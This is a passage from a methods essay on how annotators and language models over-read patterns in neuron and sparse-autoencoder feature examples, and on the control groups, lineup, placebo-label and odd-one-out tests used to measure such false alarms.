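To test whether annotators were picking up on local clusters, the researchers devised a *locality score*. They took each top-activating sentence and measured how similar it was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. They then measured how similar the top-activating sentences were to one another. If the top ten are simply a cluster of neighbours, the two sets of similarities should look alike. With each set drawn as a histogram, h₁ and h₂, the score is

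L = Σ min(h₁(i), h₂(i)) / Σ max(h₁(i), h₂(i))

where i runs over the bars. A score of 1 means that the histograms are identical, and 0 means that they do not overlap.

The average was 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for those they found meaningless. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0004). The average was higher for the meaningful directions in every corpus, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard in the two corpora drawn from Wikipedia.

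The researchers conclude that the patterns arise "primarily" from local clusters, but these numbers are too weak to support that claim. Both averages are close to zero, and the score depends on the width of the histogram bars, so it is hard to say how much of a pattern clustering explains. It is also unclear which groups they counted as meaningless. In the general Wikipedia corpus, both annotators found a pattern in every group from a neuron or random direction, yet the researchers still report a score for meaningless directions. That score must come from annotations outside the main results or from the random groups. The high rate at which annotators found patterns for random directions is better evidence that clustering matters.

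A few unusual sentences may have contributed to the illusion, but it persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% of sentences, and when they removed 10%. Unusual sentences tend to lie at the edge in many directions. In the Quora corpus, one question about a line in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of questions that were least like the others filled 48% of the top-ten places. Many of them contained quotation marks within quotation marks, film plots or equations, so annotators kept seeing the same material for different neurons. Neuron 221's questions about songs look like an example of this.

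The repetition may have weakened the blinding. An annotator who recognised a question from an earlier group could have guessed that the current group was not random, because random draws from 164,246 questions would almost never repeat one.

### How much was annotator error?

The last of the three explanations is that annotators saw patterns that were not there. The researchers cite the disagreements between annotators, and the large differences in how many patterns each person reported:

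| Annotator | Groups read | Patterns reported | Patterns per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 33 | 27 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 24 | 23 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 40 | 23 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 52 | 30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 40 | 1.60 |

(The published rates for annotators 2 and 3 are 0.92 and 0.56, which do not quite match the counts.)

Annotator 5 reported almost three times as many patterns as annotator 3 or 4. Annotators could report several patterns in one group, so the difference may partly reflect how finely they divided what they saw, not just how readily they saw patterns. For example, one person might write "military history" where another lists "war", "dates" and "place names".

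The annotators may also have read different mixes of groups. Someone who read more random groups would report fewer patterns without being more careful. This could explain the low rates only if the mix was very uneven. Across the study, individual annotators reported a pattern in 88% of the groups from neurons and random directions and in 33% of the random groups. A typical annotator who never reported more than one pattern per group would average 0.58 patterns per group only if about 55% of their groups were random, compared with a third in the study as a whole.

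The totals do not match either. Two annotators for each of 87 groups makes 174 readings, but the six annotators' groups add up to 204. The extra 30 readings must come from groups outside the main results, and the table does not show what kind of groups these were. The table suggests that people differ in how readily they report patterns, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The random groups are better evidence of false alarms, though some of the patterns people found in them may be real. The researchers attribute the 14% to topics that are common within a corpus, which would mean those patterns were there by chance. The patterns in the 11 groups on which annotators split seem more likely to be imagined, since the second person found none in the same ten sentences, though that person may have overlooked something.

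### Does the illusion occur in newer models?

Several features of the study limit how far its results apply elsewhere. BERT is an old, small model, and the study covers only its final layer, apart from an informal look at two earlier ones. Each sentence is represented by a single embedding that mixes everything about it, including topic, length and punctuation, whereas many later studies record an activation for each token and highlight the strongest ones for the annotator. The 768 numbers in the embedding are also the output of a layer, not the inner neurons that Geva and colleagues labelled. Inner neurons might do better against random directions, because there is more reason to expect each one to have a meaning of its own.

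*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) instead attributes the result to "subtle polysemanticity", meaning that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. On this view, "song titles" is an incomplete label for neuron 221, rather than a wrong one as the clustering view implies. Wikipedia's many sentences about songs could help to settle the matter. They should activate the neuron strongly if it responds to song titles as such, even if sentences with dates rank higher, but not if the label only describes a cluster of odd Quora questions.

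A more varied corpus might reduce the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examines neurons that promote one specific next word, using the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets. The top-activating texts for each neuron came from at least two of these datasets, so a pattern among them is less likely to be specific to one dataset. This argument is sensible, but it isn't a test, and the paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

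There is better evidence that newer units differ from random directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 50 neurons with 50 sparse autoencoder features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts, and the features were much easier to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how intervening on a feature changes a model's output. The effects of trained features were easier to explain in later layers, while those of random features made no sense in any layer.

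Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to repeating the comparison with random directions. They trained autoencoders on the model Gemma-2-2B, but in some they froze the weights that determine what activates each feature at their random starting values. One language model then wrote a label for each feature, and another used the label to separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Normally trained features averaged 90%, while only about 30% of features with random weights scored above 70%. Trained features therefore clearly beat random ones, unlike the neurons in BERT, though a fair number of random features still received labels that worked.

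Blind comparisons can also detect differences between models. In randomized, blinded experiments for *softmax linear units*, Anthropic researchers found that changing one mathematical function inside a model made more of its neurons seem interpretable. But they judged the neurons by "quick investigation", and a quick look at the Quora questions made neuron 221 seem to be about songs.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found much the same change of meaning between corpora. The study took features from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and had a language model label each feature separately for each of four corpora: the Pile, web pages, Wikipedia and code. Each label was based on up to ten top-activating texts.

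One Apertus feature seemed to mean something different in each of the four corpora. Its labels described titles and headings in the Pile, the ends of phrases in web pages, the passive voice in Wikipedia, and comments in assembly language (a low-level programming language) in code. The labels for a Pythia feature were more consistent. They mentioned bacteria, diseases and infections in the first three corpora and computer viruses in code, so the feature may respond to a broad idea of infection. An annotator who saw only the code would have labeled it far too narrowly.

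The usual checks can miss these changes because a label that describes only one corpus can pass a test on that corpus. For a third feature, the labels ranged from headings to assembly language, but each did fairly well when a language model used it to predict the feature's activations on text from the same corpus. The correlations between predicted and actual activations were between 0.68 and 0.82.

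van der Ben and colleagues also measured how similar the labels for each feature were. Part of any difference could come from the choice of examples, so they had the model relabel features from different random samples of the top 100 texts in a single corpus. On a scale where 1 means identical, labels from different samples had an average similarity of 0.89 for Pythia and 0.88 for Apertus. Labels from different corpora were less similar, at 0.84 and 0.82, so changing the corpus seems to matter more than changing the sample. But the scale is too insensitive to show how many features change their meaning. The Apertus feature whose four labels had nothing obvious in common still scored 0.81.

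## Adding control groups and hiding which they are

A *control group* is a group of texts that researchers assemble without using the unit under study, to see what patterns annotators report anyway. Bolukbasi and colleagues could measure their false alarms because some of the groups they read were random and they did not know which. Geva and colleagues had no control groups, so nobody can tell for how many of their 160 neurons annotators would have reported a pattern even in texts chosen without the neuron.

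### Treating the reader as a statistical test

Statisticians have the same problem with graphs. An analyst notices two clusters in a scatterplot and reports a discovery. Because the analyst did not say beforehand what would count as a discovery, a significance test for two clusters on the same data proves little.

Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, propose treating the human viewer as a statistical test. An ordinary statistical test calculates a number from the data and compares it with the numbers that chance would produce. Here, a plot replaces the number, and the viewer's report of seeing something replaces the significant result. To show what chance would produce, the researcher gives the viewer plots of *null* data, which lack the structure in question. For example, to ask whether housing costs more in American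 cities with a mild climate, they shuffle the housing costs among the cities. This keeps the same costs and climates but makes any link between them accidental.

Researchers do not need to list in advance what the viewer might notice, because any eye-catching pattern that chance can produce will also show up in the null plots and be counted. The same reasoning applies to text, so researchers can measure the false-alarm rate f even though they cannot calculate it.

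In the *Rorschach protocol*, which Buja and colleagues named after the inkblot test, a researcher records how often a viewer reports structure in a series of null plots. The rate applies only to that person and that kind of material. Viewers who know that every plot is null may stop taking the task seriously, so an administrator sets up the series to include the real plot with a known probability, at a random position. Buja and colleagues also suggest a looser version for training, in which analysts look at null plots before they see the real one.

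An annotator could practise on twenty or thirty random groups from the corpus to learn, for example, how often three out of ten Wikipedia passages happen to be about war. But practice may make the annotator more cautious, so the estimate of how often annotators find patterns in random groups should come from controls mixed into the main study.

### Building the groups and keeping the secret

A control works only if annotators cannot recognise it by anything except the lack of a pattern. The following procedure adapts the protocol to text groups:

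1. Draw the control texts from the same corpus as the real ones, with the same number per group and the same range of lengths.
2. Process both kinds of group with the same script. If it removes duplicates or cuts each text to thirty words, it should do so for the controls as well. Highlighting needs particular care. Real groups often highlight the token with the highest activation, while a token picked at random in a control would often be "the" or a comma. The simplest solution is to highlight nothing in either.
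3. Never show an annotator the same text twice, because a familiar text can give away a real group, as it may have done in the BERT study. There, the top-ten lists for the 768 neurons had 7,680 places in the Quora corpus, but only 4,551 different questions filled them.
4. Have a script, or a person who will not annotate, give each group a meaningless code and shuffle the order separately for each annotator. Nobody should open the key until all the answers are in.
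5. Tell annotators that some groups may have no pattern, but not how many. Someone who knows that half of the groups are controls may start to balance their answers.
6. Finish editing the answers before opening the key. A researcher who merges similar labels or throws out vague ones can favour the real groups without meaning to.

Researchers can check the blinding by asking annotators to guess which groups were controls. Annotators may guess well even if the blinding worked, because a strong pattern is a fair reason to think that a group is real. But if they can also pick out the real groups among those where they found no pattern, something else has revealed which groups are real.

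### How many controls, and what to do with the result

Suppose that an annotator reads 60 control groups and reports no pattern in any of them. The annotator's false-alarm rate could still be close to 5%. With a true rate f, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is (1 − f)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% only when f reaches 4.9%. Smaller numbers of controls say much less:

| Control groups read, with no false alarm | Highest false-alarm rate compatible with this (95% confidence) |
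|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For 20 or more controls, dividing 3 by the number of controls gives nearly the same answer. The first row describes the five random Quora groups in the BERT study. None of them produced a false alarm, but five groups are only weak evidence that Quora questions produce few false alarms.

Once researchers have an estimate of f, they can correct the share of groups with a reported pattern. Write r for that share. If annotators never miss a real pattern, the share of groups that contain one is

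p = (r − f) / (1 − f)

In the BERT study, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron groups and 14% of the random groups, so

p = (0.80 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14) ≈ 0.77

This is almost the same as the 0.76 from individual judgments.

This estimate of p assumes that annotators find every real pattern. If they find only 90%, the 1 in the denominator becomes 0.90 and p rises to 0.87. Both rates must also use the same counting rule. Combining the 80% of groups where both annotators found a pattern with the 33% false-alarm rate of a single annotator would give a meaningless 0.70. Sampling error matters more than either assumption. The 95% confidence interval for 20 out of 25 neuron groups runs from about 61% to 91%, which allows any p between 0.55 and 0.90. Adding more controls would not narrow that range, because it comes from the small number of real groups.

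The most doubtful assumption is that annotators report a pattern as often in the top-activating groups of a meaningless unit as in random groups. Top-activating texts often resemble one another even when the unit is meaningless, as happened with the random directions in BERT.

### The choice of control decides the answer

Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the groups from random directions. With these as the controls, the same formula gives

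p = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.1

A share can't be negative, so the best estimate is zero. For the same 25 neuron groups, the estimated share of neurons with something to find is therefore either about three-quarters or zero, depending on the control.

Both calculations are correct. The comparison with random sentences tests whether the neuron's top texts have more in common than texts drawn by chance, while the comparison with random directions tests whether the neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons. A researcher who labels neuron 221 "song titles" implies that it is more meaningful than such a mixture, so only the comparison with random directions tests the label.

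The random directions in that comparison came from a different mix of corpora than the neurons. Annotators found a pattern in all 10 random-direction groups from Quora, which made up 10 of the 33 random-direction groups but only 5 of the 25 neuron groups. Reweighting the random directions to match the neurons' mix lowers the share with a pattern only from 82% to 79%, so the mix does not explain the result. The small sample is a bigger concern because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 22 percentage points in favour of random directions to 19 points in favour of neurons, so neurons could still have a moderate advantage.

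The table compares these two controls with two others.

| Control groups | What they have in common with the real groups | What a clear difference from the real groups rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts | Corpus and format | Annotators imagined the patterns, or common topics produced them by chance |
| Texts matched for topic or length | Corpus, format, and the matched property | The matched property alone explains the patterns |
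| Top-activating texts for random directions | Corpus, format, and the trained model | Any direction in the model would do as well |
| Top-activating texts for units in an untrained network | Corpus, format, and the network's architecture | The patterns would appear without any training |

Matching controls to the top texts can hide a real effect. Suppose a unit detects football and its top texts are ten short questions about the sport. If the controls are also short questions about football, annotators will write "football" for both groups, and the unit will seem to detect nothing. Matching for length is safer because it rules out length as an explanation but still lets the topic differ. Matching for topic is useful for testing whether the unit detects something narrower, such as questions about the rules of football.

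Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that clusters of similar sentences produce the patterns in BERT. To test this, each control group could consist of a random sentence and its nine nearest neighbours in the embedding space. If annotators found patterns in these groups as often as in the neuron groups, clustering alone could explain the neurons' apparent meanings.

Researchers also have to decide which part of a unit to randomise. Korznikov and colleagues tried several options in sparse autoencoders. In one, they kept each feature's direction close to its random starting point but let training adjust the weights that determine when the feature is active. Labels for these features predicted activations with an average accuracy of 88%, almost as high as the 90% for normally trained features. One label from their constrained autoencoders was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

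They conclude that high scores do not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, which they present as a criticism of the scores rather than of autoencoders. For annotation, however, this control is too generous, because annotators read the texts that activate a feature, and training could still affect which texts those are. Their other version, in which random weights determine when a feature is active, is a fairer comparison, and its features scored much lower. A control for human labelling should therefore randomise whatever selects the texts.

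### Picking the real group out of a lineup

Buja and colleagues' other method is the *lineup protocol*, named after the police lineup. A program hides the real plot among 19 null plots, and a viewer who has not seen it picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain nothing unusual, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct choice gives a p-value of 0.05. The viewer does not need to say what is special about the plot. *Graphical inference for infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) recommends both protocols as protection against apophenia.

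In a lineup test for text, the annotator would see one group of a unit's top-activating texts and 19 control groups, and choose the group whose texts most clearly belong together. In an odd-one-out test, the annotator instead sees a single group and picks the text that doesn't belong. Control groups of random texts are easy to rule out. Using top-activating texts for random directions as controls tests whether the unit's texts have more in common than those of a random direction.

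A lineup of 20 groups of ten texts requires a lot of reading, 200 texts to test one unit. A smaller lineup needs less reading but gives weaker evidence. *Map Line-ups* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2014) shows readers six maps of cancer deaths in Texas, and only one map is real, so a guess has a 1 in 6 chance of being right.

Several annotators can make up for a small lineup. If K people each have a chance c of picking the real group by luck, the chance that k or more of them do so is

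P(X ≥ k) = Σ (K choose j) · cʲ · (1 − c)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to K

With six groups, three correct choices out of five give a p-value of about 0.035. (Buja and colleagues print the formula as P(X ≤ k), but the calculation requires P(X ≥ k).)

This formula assumes that annotators choose independently when the unit is meaningless, which is unlikely because people who share a language also share its associations. If ten texts happen to look coherent to one reader, they will probably look coherent to the next. In the extreme case, two annotators have exactly the same sense of what belongs together, and each sees the real group among 19 different controls. They both choose it when it looks more coherent than all 38 controls, which happens by luck 1 time in 39, whereas the formula gives 1 in 400. If they saw the same 19 controls, the second annotator would add no information. Researchers should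 give each annotator fresh controls and still treat the combined p-value as too low.

An annotator can also do only one lineup per unit, because they would recognize the real texts the next time. Lineups are most useful when a lot depends on one label. Mixing controls among the real groups takes less work when the goal is to estimate how many units in a model have a pattern.

### The dead salmon

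If researchers ran a lineup for each of BERT's 768 neurons, about 38 would pass by luck even if none of them detected anything. In a well-known example of this problem from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for their number.

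*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar weakness, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Its remedy is to run the same method on the real network and on B randomised versions of it. Each run produces a score T, such as how well an explanation predicts the network's behaviour. The p-value is then

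p = (1 + number of randomised versions with T at least as high as the real network's) / (B + 1)

The added 1s keep the p-value from being zero. The lowest possible value is about 0.048 with 20 randomised versions and 0.0099 with 100. The same formula gives the p-value for a correct choice in a lineup of 20, with B = 19 and no null group ranked ahead of the real one.

Annotators' answers can also serve as the score. Suppose an annotator finds a pattern covering eight of a unit's ten top texts. If annotators find a pattern at least that large in 2 of 59 control groups, the p-value is (1 + 2)/60 = 0.05. Scoring a whole network this way would take a lot of work. If T is the share of 25 units in which annotators find a pattern, 20 randomised networks would add 500 groups to read.

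The paper demonstrates the method on *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For predicting parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks. These tests did not involve annotators, but they show that a result can look impressive compared with guessing and still be no better than a stricter control.

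### Features from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of control to sparse autoencoders. For each of five Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on three versions that had learned little or nothing. The first was the model before any training. For the second, they replaced all the weights with random numbers. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

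A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to predict whether the tokens highlighted in a text were the ones that activate the feature. Scores on this task overlapped for trained and random networks in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. The result for the smallest model fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores of a similar kind separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

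The untrained networks' features are easy to understand from their top texts. One responds to "trainers", whether the word refers to tennis coaches, medical training equipment or sports shoes. Another responds to "papers", including abrasive papers, student essays and vehicle documents. A third responds to "Stark" in the names of a town in Mississippi, a lighting company and a comic-book hero. A human annotator could probably label each one within seconds.

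Such labels are, in an important sense, correct, because the texts do share the word "trainers" and the feature does respond to it. A network with fixed random weights still turns the same token into the same numbers each time, apart from the influence of the surrounding words, so information about the token can survive. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an autoencoder might be describing this simple computation correctly. In experiments with artificial data, they also found signs that random networks can preserve structure in their input and perhaps sharpen it.

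*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, which a probe can often read directly from the embeddings. It also tested whether a probe could predict a place's location from its name. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude using only the trained embeddings of a Pythia model, and still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights.

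Researchers should therefore not use the rate of patterns in an untrained network as f in the correction formula, because that would count true descriptions as mistakes. The comparison can show whether a pattern is evidence of something the model learned. If an untrained network also has a feature for "papers", finding one in a trained model reveals little about its training, even though the label is correct.

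Heap and colleagues also included a control with almost no patterns to find. They kept the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the same word no longer had a consistent effect. Labels for these features predicted activations hardly better than chance. This suggests that the labelling method does not score well on just any features, and that it scored well on the untrained networks because their features followed real properties of the text.

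A better comparison between trained and untrained networks would look at the kinds of patterns as well as their number. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while features in random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still matched their labels well.

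Annotators can record this difference by noting whether a pattern is just a repeated word, much as Geva and colleagues' students marked patterns as shallow or semantic. If annotators find a pattern in 80% of each network's groups, but half of the trained network's patterns and almost none of the untrained network's go beyond repeated words, then training has clearly made a difference that the total doesn't reflect.

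### Placebo labels

Some studies ask people whether an existing label fits, instead of asking them to write one. The control is then a wrong label. Ash, Gauthier and Widmer (2022), in *RELATIO*, used such *placebo labels* to check software that groups phrases from speeches in the US Congress. The software is meant to put phrases like "unemployment benefits" and "unemployment checks" into one cluster, which it labels with the cluster's most frequent phrase. The researchers ran it with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 clusters, and each time took 500 phrases with the software's labels and 500 with labels picked at random.

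Three freelancers rated how similar each phrase was to its label, on a scale up to 10, without knowing which labels were placebos. The real labels averaged 4.49 and the placebos 2.57. Without the placebos, 4.49 would be hard to interpret, because readers wouldn't know that arbitrary labels score more than half as high.

The placebo ratings also helped the researchers settle on 1,000 clusters. Ratings for real labels kept rising up to 2,000 clusters, but beyond 1,000 the placebo ratings rose as well. With so many clusters, several labels can refer to nearly the same thing, so a random label is more likely to fit.

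Researchers who label neurons or features could do the same by swapping labels between units and asking new annotators how well each label fits the group of text it is shown with. This would expose labels that are too vague to be useful. "Nouns and names in various contexts" would get a high rating for its own group, but also for almost any other. Researchers would need to check the swapped labels, because a model may have several units for the same topic, and a label from one would also correctly describe another. Swapping labels only between units whose labels are very different avoids this, but it also makes the swapped labels easier to reject, so the real labels will look better than they are.

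## Choosing the question: description, rating or odd one out

How often annotators raise false alarms also depends on the question they are asked. For the six invented sentences about the ferry, the suitcase and the dough, a researcher could ask annotators to describe what the sentences have in common, or to rate how clear the pattern is from 0 to 100. The researcher could also add a sentence from elsewhere and ask which one doesn't belong.

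| Question | What the annotator gives | Likely result when the texts share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| What do these texts have in common? | A label | Often a label anyway, at a rate that only controls can reveal |
| How clear is the pattern? | A number | A number above the bottom of the scale |
| Which text doesn't belong? | A choice that is right or wrong | The right choice about as often as guessing would give |

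### Asking what the texts have in common

Most labelling studies use open descriptions because only they produce a label. But the question "What do these texts have in common?" assumes that the texts share something, and taken literally, any group of texts does. Ten random sentences from Wikipedia are all in English, all contain a verb and all state facts, so "nothing" would be a false answer. The researcher wants to know whether the texts share something that most other texts lack.

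Annotators hardly used the explicit "no pattern" option in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026), though such an option ought to help. The paper's method divides a model's activations into regions, each with a centre and ten directions along which activations vary around it. Annotators read 25 texts from a region and said whether the theme was narrow, such as the word "National", or broad, such as films. For a direction within a region, they read the 12 texts at each end and said whether each set shared a meaning or a form.

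In both tasks, annotators could also answer that there was no pattern. Both people and GPT-5-mini, the language model that labelled the full sample, rarely did, so the researchers left the option out of their results.

This could mean that the texts in each region share real patterns. The instructions were stricter than those of Geva and colleagues because a pattern counted only if it appeared in most of the texts, which makes coincidences much rarer. The texts in a region also have similar activations by construction, so it would be odd if they had nothing in common.

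But the same result would appear if annotators hardly ever choose "no pattern" for any group. The instructions asked them to write a description of the main theme and only then to choose a category, so by the time they reached the option they had already looked for something to write. Suppose that they chose it for 2% of groups. The correction formula for false alarms, p = (r − f)/(1 − f), then gives very different answers depending on what they would have done with groups that have no pattern:

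| Share of patternless groups in which annotators report a pattern (f) | Share of groups with a real pattern (p) |
|---|---|
| 33% | 97% |
| 90% | 80% |
| 98% | 0% |

The study had no control groups, so f could be any of these. GPT-5-mini's answers don't show which, because a language model can be just as biased against answering "none".

Random texts from the whole corpus would be a suitable control for the regions, but not for the directions within them, because any dozen texts from a region about films will be about films, whichever direction is used to select them. A fair control would be a dozen random texts from the same region, or the texts at the ends of a random direction within it. Shafran and colleagues point out that the individual directions are partly arbitrary, since rotating all ten together describes the region equally well.

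### Making "none" a usable answer

The wording of the "none" option matters too. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a text classifier that bases its decisions on 20 "concepts", each of which picks out parts of a text. A language model summarised each concept from its top examples, with instructions to answer "No relation found" unless *all* the highlighted parts fitted one idea. By the paper's measure, between 20% and 85% of concepts had a clear meaning, depending on the dataset and on which of four methods had produced them. These concepts are different units from the regions, so the wording may not explain the whole contrast, but a "none" option can clearly attract answers.

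Researchers can also ask annotators to compare two groups of texts. In another analysis, Shafran and colleagues compared the ten nearest neighbours of an activation within its region with the ten points furthest from it. A concept counted only if the neighbours shared it and it was absent or much weaker in the distant texts. "Films" would fail this test in a region where every text is about films. Asking "What do these texts have that those texts lack?" is better than asking "What do these texts have in common?", because the annotator also sees some texts from outside the group. Researchers still need controls, because two random groups will also differ in some way.

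Open questions also steer people towards certain kinds of answers. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that their annotators often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammar, such as the active words being plural nouns. A useful check, which Shafran and colleagues gave their annotators, is to imagine paraphrasing the texts. If the pattern would survive, it concerns meaning rather than form. Mentioning form in the instructions will probably help annotators find real patterns they would otherwise miss, but it also gives them more properties to try, and so more chances to find a pattern that is only a coincidence. A researcher who changes the instructions should therefore measure the false-alarm rate again.

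### Asking for a rating

A rating lets annotators express doubt, and researchers can average it over many units. Two studies from 2024 show how this is useful. Both are dated, because autoencoders and the methods of judging them have since changed, but the studies' designs are still instructive.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) introduced a kind of autoencoder that separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how active it is. The study tested whether the new autoencoder's features were as easy to interpret as those of the standard kind. Five raters judged 150 features from the model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which kind of autoencoder had produced them. For each feature, they looked for an explanation that fitted its behaviour,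 especially on the texts that activated it most, and wrote down any they found. They also answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0 and compared the features in pairs. Both features in a pair came from the same place in the same model and went to the same rater, so a generous rater would raise both scores. The new features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.060). The researchers concluded that the new features were at least comparable to the old ones, though not definitely better.

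The blinding lapsed for one part of Gemma-7B. Because of a technical problem, raters judged the features from that part separately and so knew where they came from. This should not have favoured either kind of autoencoder, since both features in a pair came from the same part.

That conclusion is sound because it is a comparison. The study provides much less evidence about how many features of either kind respond to something describable, because the raters saw no groups without a pattern. A rater who finds an explanation for almost everything would also make two autoencoders look alike when they aren't. The researchers found weak evidence that raters differed in their judgments, and wrote that the labelling still had "a significant subjective component".

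Marks and colleagues asked annotators to describe each unit and then rate its interpretability from 0 to 100. The annotators saw the tokens that activated the unit most, the output words that changed most when the researchers removed it, and example texts with the active tokens shaded. Some units were chosen at random, and others were among the 30 most important for either matching a verb to its subject or telling a person's profession from a biography.

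| Average rating | Random units | Important for the verb task | Important for the profession task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| Features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

The random neurons provide a baseline for these scores. The features' score of 52.8 is 20 points above what the same people gave to the random neurons, which researchers generally find hard to interpret. Without that comparison, 52.8 would seem to mean that the features are about half interpretable. The placebo labels of Ash and colleagues served the same purpose.

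Even so, very different results can produce the same average rating. Random features would average about 53 if every one were moderately clear, or if half were perfectly clear and the rest nearly meaningless. The scale may also partly measure how easily people can put a pattern into words. If annotators tend to overlook grammar, they will give lower ratings to features that track it, however consistently those features behave. This could be one reason the features for the verb task scored below those for the profession task.

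Ratings can also depend on what people are shown alongside the examples. Sun and colleagues asked people to rate concepts from 1 to 5 on qualities including consistency and clarity, and showed them three top examples with a written summary of each concept. Someone who has read the summary knows what to look for, and will probably find the examples more consistent than someone who has to work out the pattern. In a separate survey, people rated their agreement with the summaries between 4.14 and 4.63 out of 5, depending on the dataset. These high scores are hard to interpret without any wrong summaries for comparison.

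### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

Of the three question types, only the odd-one-out test has a known correct answer, because the researcher planted the odd item. An annotator who imagines a pattern in unrelated texts will write a confident label and may give it a high rating, but can only guess which text is the odd one. The false-alarm rate is therefore the chance of guessing correctly, provided that nothing else gives the odd item away.

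The test comes from research on *topic models*, which sort the words of a corpus into topics according to which words tend to occur in the same documents. Researchers had usually judged such models by how well they predicted unseen documents, and simply assumed that the topics meant something to people. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, tested that assumption with two tasks:

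- **Word intrusion:** people see the five most probable words of a topic and one intruder in random order. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", people can only guess, and will be right one time in six.
- **Topic intrusion:** people see the title and opening of a document with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics, and people have to find the one that isn't. Guessing gives one in four.

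Chang and colleagues chose intruder words that were improbable in the topic being tested but common in another topic, so that people could not pick out the intruder just because it was rare.

"Reading Tea Leaves" compared three kinds of topic model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, on 8,447 articles from the *New York Times* and 10,000 from Wikipedia. Eight paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk completed each set of ten questions. The *correlated topic model*, which accounts for which topics tend to appear together, was usually the best at predicting unseen documents. With 150 topics on Wikipedia, for example, it ranked the words that occurred 852nd on average in a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 930th and 945th for the other two. But people found the word that didn't belong least often in its topics.

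A topic model can thus fit text better while its topics make less sense to people. The same could be true of autoencoders, because they are trained to reconstruct a model's activations rather than to produce features people can understand. But Chang and colleagues suggest that the test may instead have been harder for this topic model. Its topics are correlated, so an intruder may have come from a closely related topic and not looked out of place. Scores from two systems are comparable only if their intruders are equally unrelated to the rest of the group.

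Researchers should record which option each person picked as well as whether it was right, because wrong answers can also be informative. Chang and colleagues report that for a topic consisting of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", 87.5% of people chose "taxis" as the intruder, though it belonged to the topic. The topic therefore got a very low score, but most people had agreed that its other four words belonged together. If a group is really incoherent, the choices should scatter across all the options.

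Mayhew (2013), in slides also titled *Reading Tea Leaves*, objected that word intrusion measures how alike the words are rather than how well they form a topic. The words "broom", "ice", "Canada", "rock", "sheet" and "stone" make an excellent topic for an article about curling, but they look random to someone who has never watched the sport. Likewise, a unit that responds to something real can fail an odd-one-out test because the annotators don't know enough to recognize the pattern.

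### From words to activating texts

Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the test to sparse autoencoders in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They wanted to judge features without using labels, because a poor label can make a clear feature look bad and people may understand a pattern that they can't sum up in a sentence.

Each question showed five texts of 32 tokens. Four activated the feature, and the fifth activated other features but not this one. The four came from the same tenth of the feature's activating texts, ranked by activation, so that researchers could score weak activations separately from strong ones. The annotators did not know which tenth they were seeing. The questions also switched between features so that annotators would not learn a feature's pattern from one question and use it in the next.

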